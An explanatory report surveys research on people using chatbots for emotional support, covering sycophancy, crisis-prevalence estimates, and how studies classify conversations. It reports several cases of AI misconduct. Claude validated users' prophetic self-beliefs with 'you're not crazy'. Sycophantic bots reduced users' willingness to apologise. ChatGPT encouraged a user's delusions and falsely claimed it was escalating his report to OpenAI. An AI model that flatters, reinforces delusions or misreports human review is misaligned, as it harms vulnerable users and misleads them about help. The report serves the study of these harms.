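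In conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, Claude had usually endorsed what the user already believed, and had rarely made something up outright. Claude also made overconfident claims about things it could not know, most often what another person was thinking or feeling. Some users built up a belief over many messages, taking each confirmation as support for the next step.

One group of severe cases combined self-reflection, affirmation and spirituality. Users went from asking about their purpose in life to presenting themselves as prophets, chosen ones or divine beings, and kept asking for confirmation. Claude encouraged them with phrases such as "you're not crazy" and did not recommend professional help.

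Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted on them against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me". The study found no confirmed cases of distorted moral judgement, but its method only detects effects that users reveal in the same conversation. Users may never notice that they have adopted Claude's view of their marriage, for example, or may regret it later without coming back to say so.

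Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average in a separate sample of more than half a million conversations that users had rated. Ratings were still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because many of those users had already expressed regret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the people who give ratings may have changed along with the models.

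### Being heard and being agreed with

Critics worry that a chatbot that always validates people will keep them stuck. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that a therapist has to challenge avoidance and one-sided stories, and that sycophancy "removes this capacity entirely". Several people interviewed for the study called their chatbot a "yes-man". After months of use, one said it seemed ready to validate them no matter what they said.

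Anthropic found no sycophancy in most guidance conversations. But it also found, in its 2025 study, that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of conversations involving companionship, counselling, coaching or interpersonal advice, and usually for safety reasons. Anthropic recognises that people may get used to "endless empathy", which human relationships rarely provide, but points out that they can also raise sensitive subjects without fear of being judged or shut down.

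Users describe that benefit too. Huang and colleagues quote someone who sees a therapist only every month or two and vents to an AI in between. Another user, who had felt emotionally numb, became more aware of their feelings after they began opening up to characters on Character.AI, but also warned against letting an algorithm become a "yes man".

*What Users Cannot See* (2026), which examines GPT-5.6's replies to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit, distinguishes validating an emotion from reinforcing the person's interpretation of events. If a user's sister did not invite them to a party, a chatbot can acknowledge the feeling by saying "It hurts to be left out" without adding "She did it to humiliate you," which would endorse a theory about someone it has never heard from. Friends sometimes confuse the two as well, and psychologists have found that going over the same grievance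 with a supportive friend can make the feelings more intense.

The 2025 experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's agreement can itself do harm. 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds of conversation with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and trusted the chatbot more.

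Both groups could tell their story to an attentive listener, so being heard does not explain the difference. In a companion experiment with written scenarios, the effect appeared whether the reply sounded human or machine-like, so a friendly tone is an unlikely cause. The researchers measured only what people intended to do, and only right after the conversation. They also had no comparison group that went without a conversation, so the experiments cannot show whether being heard helped.

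The evidence against validation is strongest when a chatbot passes judgement on other people or on what really happened. OpenAI's researchers raise a similar concern in an internal document described by Faisal, warning that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions. There is much less evidence that sympathy alone does harm, and it may be what someone who has told nobody else came for.

### Why a log rarely shows what someone wanted

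"Did I mess up?" can be a request for an honest opinion or for comfort. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, found that people expect objective information more often when they ask an AI a question than when they ask another person the same question.

Language models do not seem to make that adjustment. When Cheng and colleagues asked models to describe what users wanted, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in their answers about personal advice and conflicts. The researchers think this is because models learn from conversations between people, in which a friend who asks "Did I mess up?" often wants reassurance. This could affect research as well as replies, because the classifiers that sort conversation logs are usually language models and might count people as wanting affirmation when they had hoped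 for a frank answer.

Human readers find it hard to tell too. Cheng and colleagues gave annotators 90 messages, each with three guesses about the user that a model had ranked first, fifth and tenth in likelihood. The annotators chose the top guess more than 40% of the time for every model, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The task was hard because all three guesses were plausible, but a researcher reading a log faces a similar difficulty.

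Many people probably want both objectivity and validation. One person in the study had told a colleague that it was unhealthy to be fat, and asked whether that was wrong. A Llama model scored the message 0.8 out of 1 for seeking objectivity and 0.6 for seeking validation. Those scores seem reasonable for someone who feels guilty and wants to know how bad the remark was, but hopes to hear that it wasn't very bad.

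The user's next message helps only a little in working out what they wanted. Someone who replies "thank you, that's what I thought" may have wanted agreement, or may have found the reasoning convincing. Even "be brutally honest" is ambiguous, because people sometimes write it when they are fairly sure the honest answer will be kind.

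## How far do people use chatbots as therapists or in a crisis?

In a therapy-like request, the user treats the chatbot as a counsellor and works on their own symptoms, thoughts or past. "I've felt like this since March. Can you help me work out why?" is therapy-like, whereas "What are the symptoms of depression?" is only a request for information. A crisis is more urgent, such as when someone is thinking about suicide or losing touch with reality. OpenAI's estimates suggest that well under 1% of ChatGPT users show signs of such a crisis in a given week, but that is still more than a million people.

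### What people want from a chatbot in a counsellor's role

Some people only vent. They describe a terrible week and want a reaction, but don't plan to change anything. Others practise a coping skill, such as slowing their breathing or testing a frightening thought against the evidence. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, one participant who was also in therapy used AI to get through panic attacks.

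People also ask chatbots for a diagnosis, for instance "Is this ADHD, or am I just lazy?" Anthropic found in 2025 that when Claude pushed back in counselling conversations, it was often because someone wanted a diagnosis or professional therapy, which Claude can't provide. Another common reason was that the person had expressed an intention to harm themselves. Claude also frequently referred people in these conversations to professionals.

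People can also use chatbots alongside therapy. Someone might ask for help choosing what to bring up in their next session, or paste in notes from a past session and ask what the therapist meant by "avoidance". One person in the survey used AI to organise their thoughts before therapy, but also found it hard to stop using it and felt distressed about needing it. ChatGPT often forgot what this person had told it, which made them feel worse. Forgetting probably matters more when someone has to explain a trauma again than when they are working on a spreadsheet. About 81% of the sample had received generic or repetitive replies, and people who got more of them tended to report worse outcomes.

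Only 34% of these people wanted AI to act like a therapist, yet at least 70% of the participants at risk endorsed particular things that therapists do, such as checking a belief against reality. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that people want parts of therapy without its procedures, its reporting duties or the demands of dealing with another person.

Anthropic's counselling category includes both people in difficulty and professionals doing paperwork. A therapist writing a case note and a patient who can't sleep may both mention panic attacks and treatment plans. Anthropic does not report the size of each group, so the category can't be used to count people in difficulty. Anthropic also mentions people developing "mental health skills", which could mean a patient practising an exercise or a trainee learning to teach it. To separate personal from professional use, a classifier would have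 to determine whose problem the conversation is about.

### People with suicidal thoughts and other serious concerns

Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed people whom most studies of chatbot users miss. Of the 202 participants, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, including passive ones such as wishing not to wake up. About a tenth had been psychiatric inpatients, and 43.1% scored in the range for serious distress on a standard questionnaire. All of them had used a chatbot for emotional support, so the survey cannot be used to estimate what share of people with suicidal thoughts use chatbots this way.

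They also had reasons besides worry about burdening others for choosing a chatbot over a person. More than a quarter (27.7%) did not think their concern was serious enough for professional help. Some of them may have been right, but others may have felt this way when they most needed help.

Participants rated the importance of eight goals and how often AI helped them reach each one. AI came closest to meeting expectations on practical problem-solving and fell furthest short on staying safe from suicidal or self-harm urges. Of the 107 people who considered staying safe very or extremely important, 65 said AI helped often or almost every time, while the other 42 said it helped less often.

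Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of participants at some point, and nearly all of those participants thought AI should do this. But Varadarajan and colleagues found no detectable link between these suggestions and contacting a professional, contacting a trusted person, or delaying action on an urge. Most participants already had a therapist or medication, so they may have learned little from a referral.

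Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00). The chatbot may have prompted some of these contacts, but people with a close friend are also more likely to mention that friend, which gives the chatbot someone to suggest.

Participants also ranked six possible replies to a person who discloses suicidal thoughts. They most preferred the reply that acknowledged what the person had said and then gave standard crisis resources. They were divided on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

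Varadarajan and colleagues scored the rankings from −3, when a person ranked all three replies offering conversation first, to +3, when a person ranked all three offering resources or a human first. The average was +1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The people clinicians would most want to refer were therefore the least keen on being referred. The question was hypothetical, and people might choose differently in an actual crisis.

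### Counting crises among hundreds of millions of users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the best-known estimates of how many users are in crisis. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, reviewed its definitions with outside experts, and then estimated how often those signs appeared in ChatGPT traffic. In the post, OpenAI calls the estimates an initial analysis and gives no sample size or margin of error for them.

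| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (broader definition) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people, the figure that the Australian Psychological Society also gives. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, put weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new crisis percentages. Applying the old percentage to 900 million users gives 1.35 million people, as Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) did in August. The extra 150,000 people come entirely from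 the growth in users, because the calculation keeps the share at 0.15%, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it has changed.

The three rows of the table cannot be added to get a total number of people because, according to OpenAI, some users show signs of more than one problem, and these users appear in several rows. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* refers to "roughly three million" users, which is about the sum of the rows. If the estimates are right, the number of different people is between 1.2 million, if the categories overlap as much as possible, and just under 3 million, if they do not overlap at all. The higher figure also counts emotional attachment as an emergency. OpenAI's concern there is a bond with ChatGPT that comes at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is serious but usually less urgent than suicidal intent.

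The first row defines the share of users and the share of messages differently. A user counts only if a conversation contains explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but a message can also count for implicit signs, or for suicidal thoughts without any intent. Someone who writes "everyone would be better off without me" could therefore add to the share of messages but not to the share of users. Because of this mismatch, dividing one share by the other would not show how much such people write.

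Rare events are hard to measure even with perfect definitions. If 0.05% of messages qualify, a random sample of 10,000 would contain five on average, but could easily contain two or nine by chance. Finding about 500 examples would mean reading a million messages, so in practice a program has to do the search. OpenAI acknowledges that its system must tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

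With so many users, a change of 0.05 percentage points in the first estimate would add or remove 400,000 people. The true figure could be lower because of false alarms, or higher because some people hide their intentions or only hint at them. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved, and that later measurements might not be comparable with these.

OpenAI also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. This rate does not measure how well anyone can recognise a user in crisis, so it does not show how accurate the crisis figures are.

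*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* puts ChatGPT's weekly volume of conversations about suicide at several times that of 988, the American crisis line. The comparison conveys the scale, but ChatGPT has users worldwide, while 988 serves one country. People also contact a crisis line deliberately, whereas a program identified the ChatGPT users from what they wrote.

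### Who reads a flagged conversation?

Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that when ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

OpenAI later said that when its systems detect a user planning to harm someone else, they send the conversation to a small trained team, which can ban the account. It said ChatGPT directs users who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). That policy may leave some people in danger, but fear of the consequences of telling a professional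 was one reason people in the American survey used AI. If OpenAI reported them to the police, some would presumably stop telling ChatGPT too.

Waldvogel and De Vynck, in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, report a case in which OpenAI followed the procedure for threats to others. It contacted the FBI about a user who, according to a police affidavit, had been describing violent plans against his former girlfriend since March. The FBI notified police in Florida in May, and they arrested him that month. The user had allegedly also talked about harming himself.

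Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes OpenAI's review team as "a tiny group" responsible for millions of messages and unable to keep up with the disturbing ones. If this is accurate, the number of conversations the team reads depends on its staffing and is a poor guide to how many users are in trouble.

OpenAI also lets parents who link their account to a teenager's receive safety notifications in a crisis, and in February 2026 it announced a similar feature for adults, who would choose a trusted contact. The alerts for parents do not always work. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on such failures in October.

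*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible replies, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. The contractors do not see usernames, and a program tries to remove personal details first, though it can miss some. Their instructions tell them to escalate any potential safety concern. A contractor may therefore read about a user's crisis while checking the quality of ChatGPT's answers. Some users whose messages Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself.

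ChatGPT has also misled at least one user about human review. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks's delusions about saving the world. When Brooks realised this and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this a false promise. Someone in a crisis who believed such a message might wait for help that was not coming.

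### The case for chatbots and the clinical objections

The argument for using chatbots this way begins with the shortage of care. Varadarajan and colleagues cite figures showing that nearly half of American adults with a mental illness received no treatment in 2024, and that over 163 million Americans live in areas with too few mental health providers. A chatbot costs little or nothing and is available immediately.

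Their own survey supports a slightly different argument. Only 15.3% of participants had gone without professional care for the past year, so most were using AI alongside care. They mainly used the chatbot to say things they were unwilling to tell other people. Another 16.3% said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. For some of them, a chatbot may be much better than nothing, but it may also have replaced people they used to talk to. It isn't possible to tell which from the survey.

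About three-quarters of participants found their chatbot conversations helpful or relieving often or very often, and only 3.0% found them harmful that often. People whose chatbot helped them organise their thoughts were more likely to report holding off from acting on an urge. But the researchers recruited people who had used AI for support in the past year. Anyone who tried it once and disliked it had less reason to take part, and a survey cannot include people who died.

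Clinical trials provide stronger evidence of benefit, though for different chatbots and patients. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls* cites an analysis that combined more than 35 studies and found moderate-to-large improvements in distress and depression. Varadarajan and colleagues point out that the trials generally used specialised chatbots with people who had mild to moderate symptoms, and excluded those at high risk. The trials therefore don't show whether ChatGPT helps someone in a crisis as much as a specialised chatbot helps a person with mild depression.

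Clinicians' first objection is that the people at greatest risk report the most harm. In the American survey, 54.0% of participants said AI had at some point done at least one of three things: normalised a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with them, and 90.5% among the 21 who had been psychiatric inpatients. Participants with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits.

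More frequent use does not explain this pattern, because people who used AI more for emotional support were no more likely to report such behaviour. People with worse difficulties may have conversations that give the chatbot more chances to respond badly, or they may remember and interpret its replies differently. The definition is also broad enough to include a single remark that discouraged someone from calling a friend. Even so, the finding is a good reason not to judge safety by average satisfaction.

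Chatbots also seem least reliable when the danger is ambiguous. Varadarajan and colleagues cite research in which models answered questions about suicide appropriately at very high and very low levels of risk but departed from expert judgement at intermediate levels. This is worrying because many people hint before they say anything explicit. However, most such tests use a single message, so they might miss mistakes that build up over a long conversation or a chatbot's recovery from a poor start.

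OpenAI has tried to reduce these failures. It estimates that its October 2025 update cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use. On more than 1,000 test conversations chosen for their difficulty, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77%. The remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use, because these cases were deliberately hard. In 2026 OpenAI added short summaries of safety concerns from earlier conversations, which should help ChatGPT recognise a danger that no single message makes clear. In its tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on the default model at the time. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT's replies but did not measure what happened to the users.

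Another objection is that a chatbot has no duty to act, which better replies would not change. A doctor who believes a patient is in immediate danger can hold them for treatment against their will. Ateev Mehrotra, a researcher, told Fortune (2025) that chatbots had mostly responded to suicidal thoughts by giving the person a hotline number and leaving them to deal with the problem. American regulation does not make up for the lack of such a duty. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls* reports that the Food and Drug Administration does not oversee general-purpose models, because their makers do not claim that they treat anything.

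A chatbot can also make it easier to keep a crisis secret. The August 2026 NPR story concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died after confiding in ChatGPT that she was suicidal. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, but she did not tell them, her therapist or her best friend about her suicidal thoughts. A therapist who had known might have been able to intervene, though Rottenberg might have told nobody even without ChatGPT.

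Varadarajan and colleagues propose that a chatbot could help users confide in someone by helping them choose a person who feels safe, write a short message, or rehearse saying something difficult. This would suit people who worry about being a burden, and it fits the survey's finding about suggesting friends and relatives. However, nobody in the study tried it.

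## How are millions of conversations sorted into emotional and other?

The main studies of Claude and ChatGPT all use a language model to classify conversations. Researchers give the model each conversation with a written question, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support, and count the answers. Sorting this many conversations by hand would be impractical. One person reading the 4,459,238 Claude conversations in Anthropic's 2025 sample at one a minute, day and night, would need about eight and a half years. The studies give the model different amounts of text and ask it different questions, so the same conversation can count as emotional in one study and as a writing task in another.

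### From a transcript to a count

One of the simplest classifiers that Chatterji and colleagues ran on ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with emotion. It separated work from everything else, in four steps that the emotional classifiers share:

1. The researchers prepare the transcript. A program removes personal details, and they cut any message longer than 5,000 characters, because very long texts can make the labels less consistent.
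2. They attach a written question, in this case whether the user's last message seems likely to be part of a job. They add an example of each answer: rewriting a complaint to HR is work, and asking whether ice reduces pimples is not.
3. They restrict the answers. Here the model may return only a 1 or a 0.
4. A program adds up the answers and works out a share. Chatterji and colleagues weighted theirs to match the number of messages people sent each day.

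Sorting conversations into emotional and other doesn't require training a new model. The wording of the written question largely defines the category, so a small change to it can move many conversations in or out.

Transcripts often contain requests, and a model that reads "write a poem about autumn" might write the poem instead of returning a label. In *openai-classifier-prompts*, the GitHub user cipherself (2025) reproduced the prompts from the study's appendix. In the prompt about work, the researchers tell the model not to follow any instructions in the transcript. Anthropic ends its prompts with the opening words of the model's reply, so the model only has to fill in the answer. It also tells the model not to hesitate over sensitive topics, presumably because a cautious model might refuse to label a conversation about sex or self-harm.

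Chatterji and colleagues point out that many of their categories describe what the user intended, which nobody can observe directly. They treat each label as the best guess a person would make from the same text.

### Anthropic's 2025 study

For its 2025 study, Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, two questions. The first was whether the main purpose of a conversation was to generate content. If so, Anthropic removed the conversation. Content includes cover letters, translations, social media posts and non-interactive stories, but not help with a personal letter to a friend.

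Anthropic added this step after a pilot on WildChat, a public collection of chats, picked up many adverts for coaching businesses, sample assessment reports and pieces of fiction. These share a vocabulary with emotional conversations but are mostly tasks. But the step probably also excludes someone who deals with a divorce by asking Claude for a short story about one.

For the second question, the model chose which of seven options described the conversation, and it could choose more than one. Six were the affective types, from interpersonal advice to sexual roleplay, and the seventh was "other". The options appeared in random order so that no type was favored by always coming first. If the model chose only "other", the conversation was excluded from the sample.

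Some of the definitions are broader or narrower than their names suggest. Counselling covers problems at work, in a marriage or in education, whether or not the person has a disorder. Coaching leaves out business advice and sports coaching. Writing a comforting message for someone else counts as "other", even if the user is upset about the same event.

Anthropic also counted a conversation as roleplay only if it had at least four user messages, reasoning that anything shorter is hardly an interaction. Claude discourages romantic roleplay, so some users presumably give up after a message or two, and the study misses those attempts.

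These steps left 131,484 affective conversations, each counted once even if it had several labels. Anthropic ignored files and attachments, so the classifier received only the text. If a user uploaded a screenshot of a partner's messages and asked "what does he mean by this?", the classifier had only that question and Claude's reply.

Anthropic used another definition to check what its categories missed. It asked a model whether a conversation was "emotionally significant or of substantial emotional importance to the user". The model was told to consider strong feelings, difficult life events, identity and self-worth, among other things. This definition comes closer to the need behind a conversation than a list of types does, but the model has to guess more about the user.

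### How Clio describes conversations that nobody reads

A conversation labeled as coaching could be about a job search or the nature of consciousness. To identify the topics, Anthropic used Clio, a tool its researchers introduced in 2024.

Clio first uses a model to summarize the overall topic of each conversation in one or two English sentences, without names, places, contact details or other proper nouns. One example in the prompt is "The user asked for advice on how to fix a broken dishwasher."

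A program then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers. Suppose one person asks how to raise money worries with a husband, another how to split bills with a girlfriend, and a third whether to tell a fiancé about a debt. Their summaries would probably end up in the same group despite sharing few words.

Next, a larger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compares the summaries in a group with summaries from other groups. It writes a two-sentence description of the group and a name of at most ten words. This group might be named "Discuss money problems with a romantic partner". Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, with broad subjects at the top. The researchers work with the names, descriptions and sizes of the groups rather than the conversations.

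The two methods complement each other. A classifier requires researchers to choose the categories beforehand, while Clio can find subjects that nobody thought to list. For example, Anthropic reported that people seeking companionship wrote about existential dread, though it hadn't asked the model to look for that subject.

A summary of a conversation's overall topic leaves out whatever the user mentioned only in passing. If a student spends an hour on a thesis chapter and writes once that they can't see the point of going on, the summary will probably be about the thesis. The names given to groups of conversations are also somewhat arbitrary, because Anthropic runs the naming step with much more randomness than its classifiers, and a second run could describe the same group differently.

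People read a small number of conversations to check the labels, but only ones that users had chosen to share with Anthropic, for instance by submitting feedback. Outsiders have had little chance to examine the rest. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with three outside groups: a language technology lab at Stanford, a psychology lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

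### Twenty-five questions about affective cues

Phang and colleagues were less interested in the subject of a conversation than in signs of emotion or attachment within it. Their set of classifiers, EmoClassifiersV1, consists of 25 separate questions. Five are broad and apply to the whole conversation:

- Loneliness covers language that suggests isolation.
- Vulnerability covers openness about struggles or sensitive emotions.
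- Problematic use covers signs of compulsive or unhealthy use.
- Self-esteem covers self-doubt and statements about one's worth.
- Potential dependence covers hints that the user relies on ChatGPT for emotional support or validation.

The other twenty look for specific cues. Some of them concern what ChatGPT wrote, not what the user wrote.

| What the classifier examines | Number | Examples of cues |
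|---|---|---|
| A user's message | 12 | Seeking support, sharing a problem, thanking ChatGPT for being there, preferring it to friends |
| ChatGPT's message | 6 | Calling the user "honey", claiming to be sentient, asking a personal question |
| A message and its reply | 2 | Agreeing on a title such as "girlfriend", asking for private information |

The five broad classifiers determine which narrow ones run. Phang and colleagues tied each narrow classifier to one or more broad ones, and ran it only if at least one of those returned a yes. Otherwise they recorded a no for the narrow classifier. A conversation about a spreadsheet would normally go through only the five broad classifiers.

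This saves a lot of computing. The study made roughly 36 million classifications on just over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, or about 12 per conversation, instead of the 25 needed to run every classifier. The drawback is that a mistake by the broad classifiers can keep the narrow ones from running. If the broad classifiers miss a user's loneliness, for example, the study may also miss that the user called ChatGPT their best friend.

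In the basic version, the model classifies one marked message at a time as yes, no or unsure for a given cue, using earlier messages only as context. Phang and colleagues instruct it to ignore the content of any story or image the user has requested, so a heartbroken character in a user's novel should not count. If any message gets a yes, the whole conversation is flagged for that cue.

They changed this procedure for the 3 million conversations from ChatGPT itself, and asked about each conversation as a whole in a single query. They kept the message-by-message version for the 31,857 conversations from the 28-day experiment that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The two versions could easily give different results. If a conversation has forty messages about a holiday and one about a painful divorce, a model may rate the whole conversation as showing little vulnerability, while the message-by-message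 version would assess the divorce message separately.

The single-yes rule favours long conversations, so Phang and colleagues also tried an adjusted score. They imagined drawing K messages at random from a conversation, where K is the length of a standard conversation, and calculated the chance of drawing at least one that the classifier had marked. For a conversation of N messages, m of them marked, the score is

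1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If K is 5, one marked message in a conversation of five gives a score of 1. One in a conversation of twenty gives 0.25, and four in twenty give about 0.72. A conversation shorter than K scores 1 if it has any marked message and 0 if it has none. Phang and colleagues used the simple yes or no for their main results, because it is easier to interpret.

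EmoClassifiersV1 gives a separate rate for each cue, with no overall label for emotional use. The rates can differ a great deal. For example, ChatGPT asks personal questions far more often than it uses pet names. The rates also depend on the chatbot. Phang and colleagues note that a model with a more engaging personality may express affection whatever the user does, so an update to ChatGPT could raise some of the rates even if what people want from it stays the same.

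The 3 million conversations that Phang and colleagues analysed were all in English and all took place in Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud.

Phang and colleagues later wrote a larger set, EmoClassifiersV2, with 53 classifiers. Each includes criteria that clarify its question, and some have alternative wordings so that researchers can compare the answers. V2 has no gate, and with so many classifiers it would have been expensive to run on millions of conversations. They used it only on conversations from the experiment. The prompts for both sets are public.

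### One topic for each message

Chatterji and colleagues wanted to describe everything people do with ChatGPT, so emotional use was one category among others such as cooking, coding and homework. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations, picked one message from each, and had GPT-5 mini assign it only one of 24 topics.

The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. In the study's example, the user had just asked for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. Labelling whole conversations would have given more context, but some people use one thread for everything, so no single topic would fit it.

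Each conversation contributes one message, so a chat of three messages seems to count as much as one of three hundred. The study's weights correct for how many messages people sent on each day, not for the length of each conversation.

The topic closest to emotional use is "Relationships and Personal Reflection". The prompt that cipherself reproduced defines it as discussing personal reflections or seeking advice on relationships and feelings. Examples in the prompt show what the topic includes and excludes.

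| What the user writes | Topic |
|---|---|
| That their wife is mad at them and they don't know what to do | Relationships and Personal Reflection |
| That they are feeling worried | Relationships and Personal Reflection |
| A question about what to do for a tenth anniversary | Relationships and Personal Reflection |
| A request for an apology email to their boss | Personal Writing or Communication |
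| A request for tips on reducing stress | Health, Fitness, Beauty or Self-Care |
| That they want ChatGPT to be their AI girlfriend | Games and Role Play |
| That they had an awesome day, and how was ChatGPT's? | Greetings and Chitchat |

The category therefore includes some requests that don't express an emotional need, such as choosing a restaurant for an anniversary. It also leaves out many people who are stressed, who want a chatbot as a partner, or who need help apologizing. A request to make a break-up text kinder would probably count as editing, and a sad poem about an empty house as fiction. None of the 24 topics is about religion, death or the meaning of life.

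Chatterji and colleagues combine this topic with chitchat and roleplay in a group called "Self-Expression". The group includes both people who treat the chatbot as a boyfriend or girlfriend and people who play word games with it.

A separate classifier sorts the same messages by intent. "Asking" means seeking information or advice, "Doing" means wanting the chatbot to produce something, and "Expressing" means neither. Expressing doesn't reliably identify emotional messages, because it would include "ok, got it" and leave out a desperate question about a marriage, which counts as Asking.

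Other researchers have since reused the topics. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) applied them to 37,845 conversations from Australian users of WildChat in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) applied them to donated chats, using the same model and the published prompt, but labelled each conversation as a whole. The shared labels make it possible to compare results across studies, although a share of conversations and a share of sampled messages measure different things.

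The change of unit also affects how conversations with several requests are classified. The prompt instructs the model to choose the topic most relevant to the last message, which makes sense for a sampled message. For a whole conversation, this instruction gives extra weight to how it ended, and people who have confided in a chatbot may well end with something practical.

### A request for guidance, and a vote among three models

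In its 2026 study, Anthropic switched from looking for emotional conversations to looking for requests for personal guidance. It sorted these requests into nine domains drawn from earlier research on AI and guidance, and the domains covered 98% of the conversations.

Anthropic first filtered its sample for unique users, so a person who consulted Claude forty times about one divorce counts about as much as someone who asked once about a pension. The resulting figure of 6% is still not the share of people who ask Claude for guidance, because many people whose sampled conversation was about something else must have asked for guidance on another day.

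Each conversation could have only one domain, whereas the 2025 study had allowed several types. A conversation about a marriage suffering because of a debt would fall under either relationships or finance.

The method in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) needs no access to a company's logs, so outsiders can copy it. The researchers wanted examples of real emotional support to train models to repeat themselves less when comforting people. They took English conversations of at least three turns from WildChat and from SENSE-7, a smaller collection of supportive dialogues, and showed the first three messages of each to three publicly downloadable models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

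Each of the three models classified whether the user was seeking emotional support or comfort, as in "I just need to vent; please listen to me." Much of the prompt follows one that Phang and colleagues had published. A conversation was kept if at least two models labeled it as seeking support, which left 322 conversations, including 69 from SENSE-7.

Voting helps when the models make different mistakes. If each of them wrongly accepted one conversation in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, at least two would wrongly accept the same conversation only about 3% of the time. But models are trained on much of the same text and probably misclassify many of the same messages, so the benefit is likely smaller.

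Reading only the opening of each conversation reduces the amount of text to process, and someone who wants comfort may well say so early. But this method is more likely to miss people who start with a task and confide later, like many of those Shi and colleagues describe. Missing them matters little for training data, which needs only a few hundred clear examples. It would be a serious problem for estimating how common emotional support is, but Zhan and colleagues do not use the 322 conversations for that.

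### One conversation in every design

In an invented example, Lena, who works in an accounts department, sends a chatbot six messages one evening. In the first, she explains that a colleague keeps presenting her figures as his own, and asks whether she should speak to him or to their manager first. In the second, she adds that the manager likes him. In the third, she writes that she has been lying awake until three going over it, and feels pathetic for letting it get to her. In the last three, she asks for tips on falling asleep, an email inviting the colleague to talk on Thursday, and a shorter version of that email.

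The table gives the labels that the published definitions suggest. The real classifiers might decide some of them differently.

| Design | What the model sees | Likely labels | Does it count as emotional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The whole conversation | Not content creation; interpersonal advice and counselling | Yes |
| Phang and colleagues, basic version | Each message, with the earlier ones as context | Vulnerability and self-esteem at the gate, then sharing problems | Yes for some cues, no for others |
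| Chatterji and colleagues | One message, with up to ten earlier ones | Relationships for messages 1 to 3, self-care for 4, writing or editing for 5 and 6 | Depends on the message drawn |
| *Conversation-Level Evidence* | The whole conversation | Writing or editing, because of how it ends | Probably not |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The whole conversation | Personal guidance, in the career domain | Not asked; it counts as guidance |
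| Zhan and colleagues | Lena's first two messages and the reply between them | No request for comfort | No |

The content-creation test is the least certain of these. Anthropic's examples separate work documents from a personal letter to a friend, and an email to a colleague about a grievance resembles both. Lena's conversation probably passes because she mostly asks for advice. In the 2026 study, a model could also reasonably classify it under relationships rather than career, since her problem is with a person.

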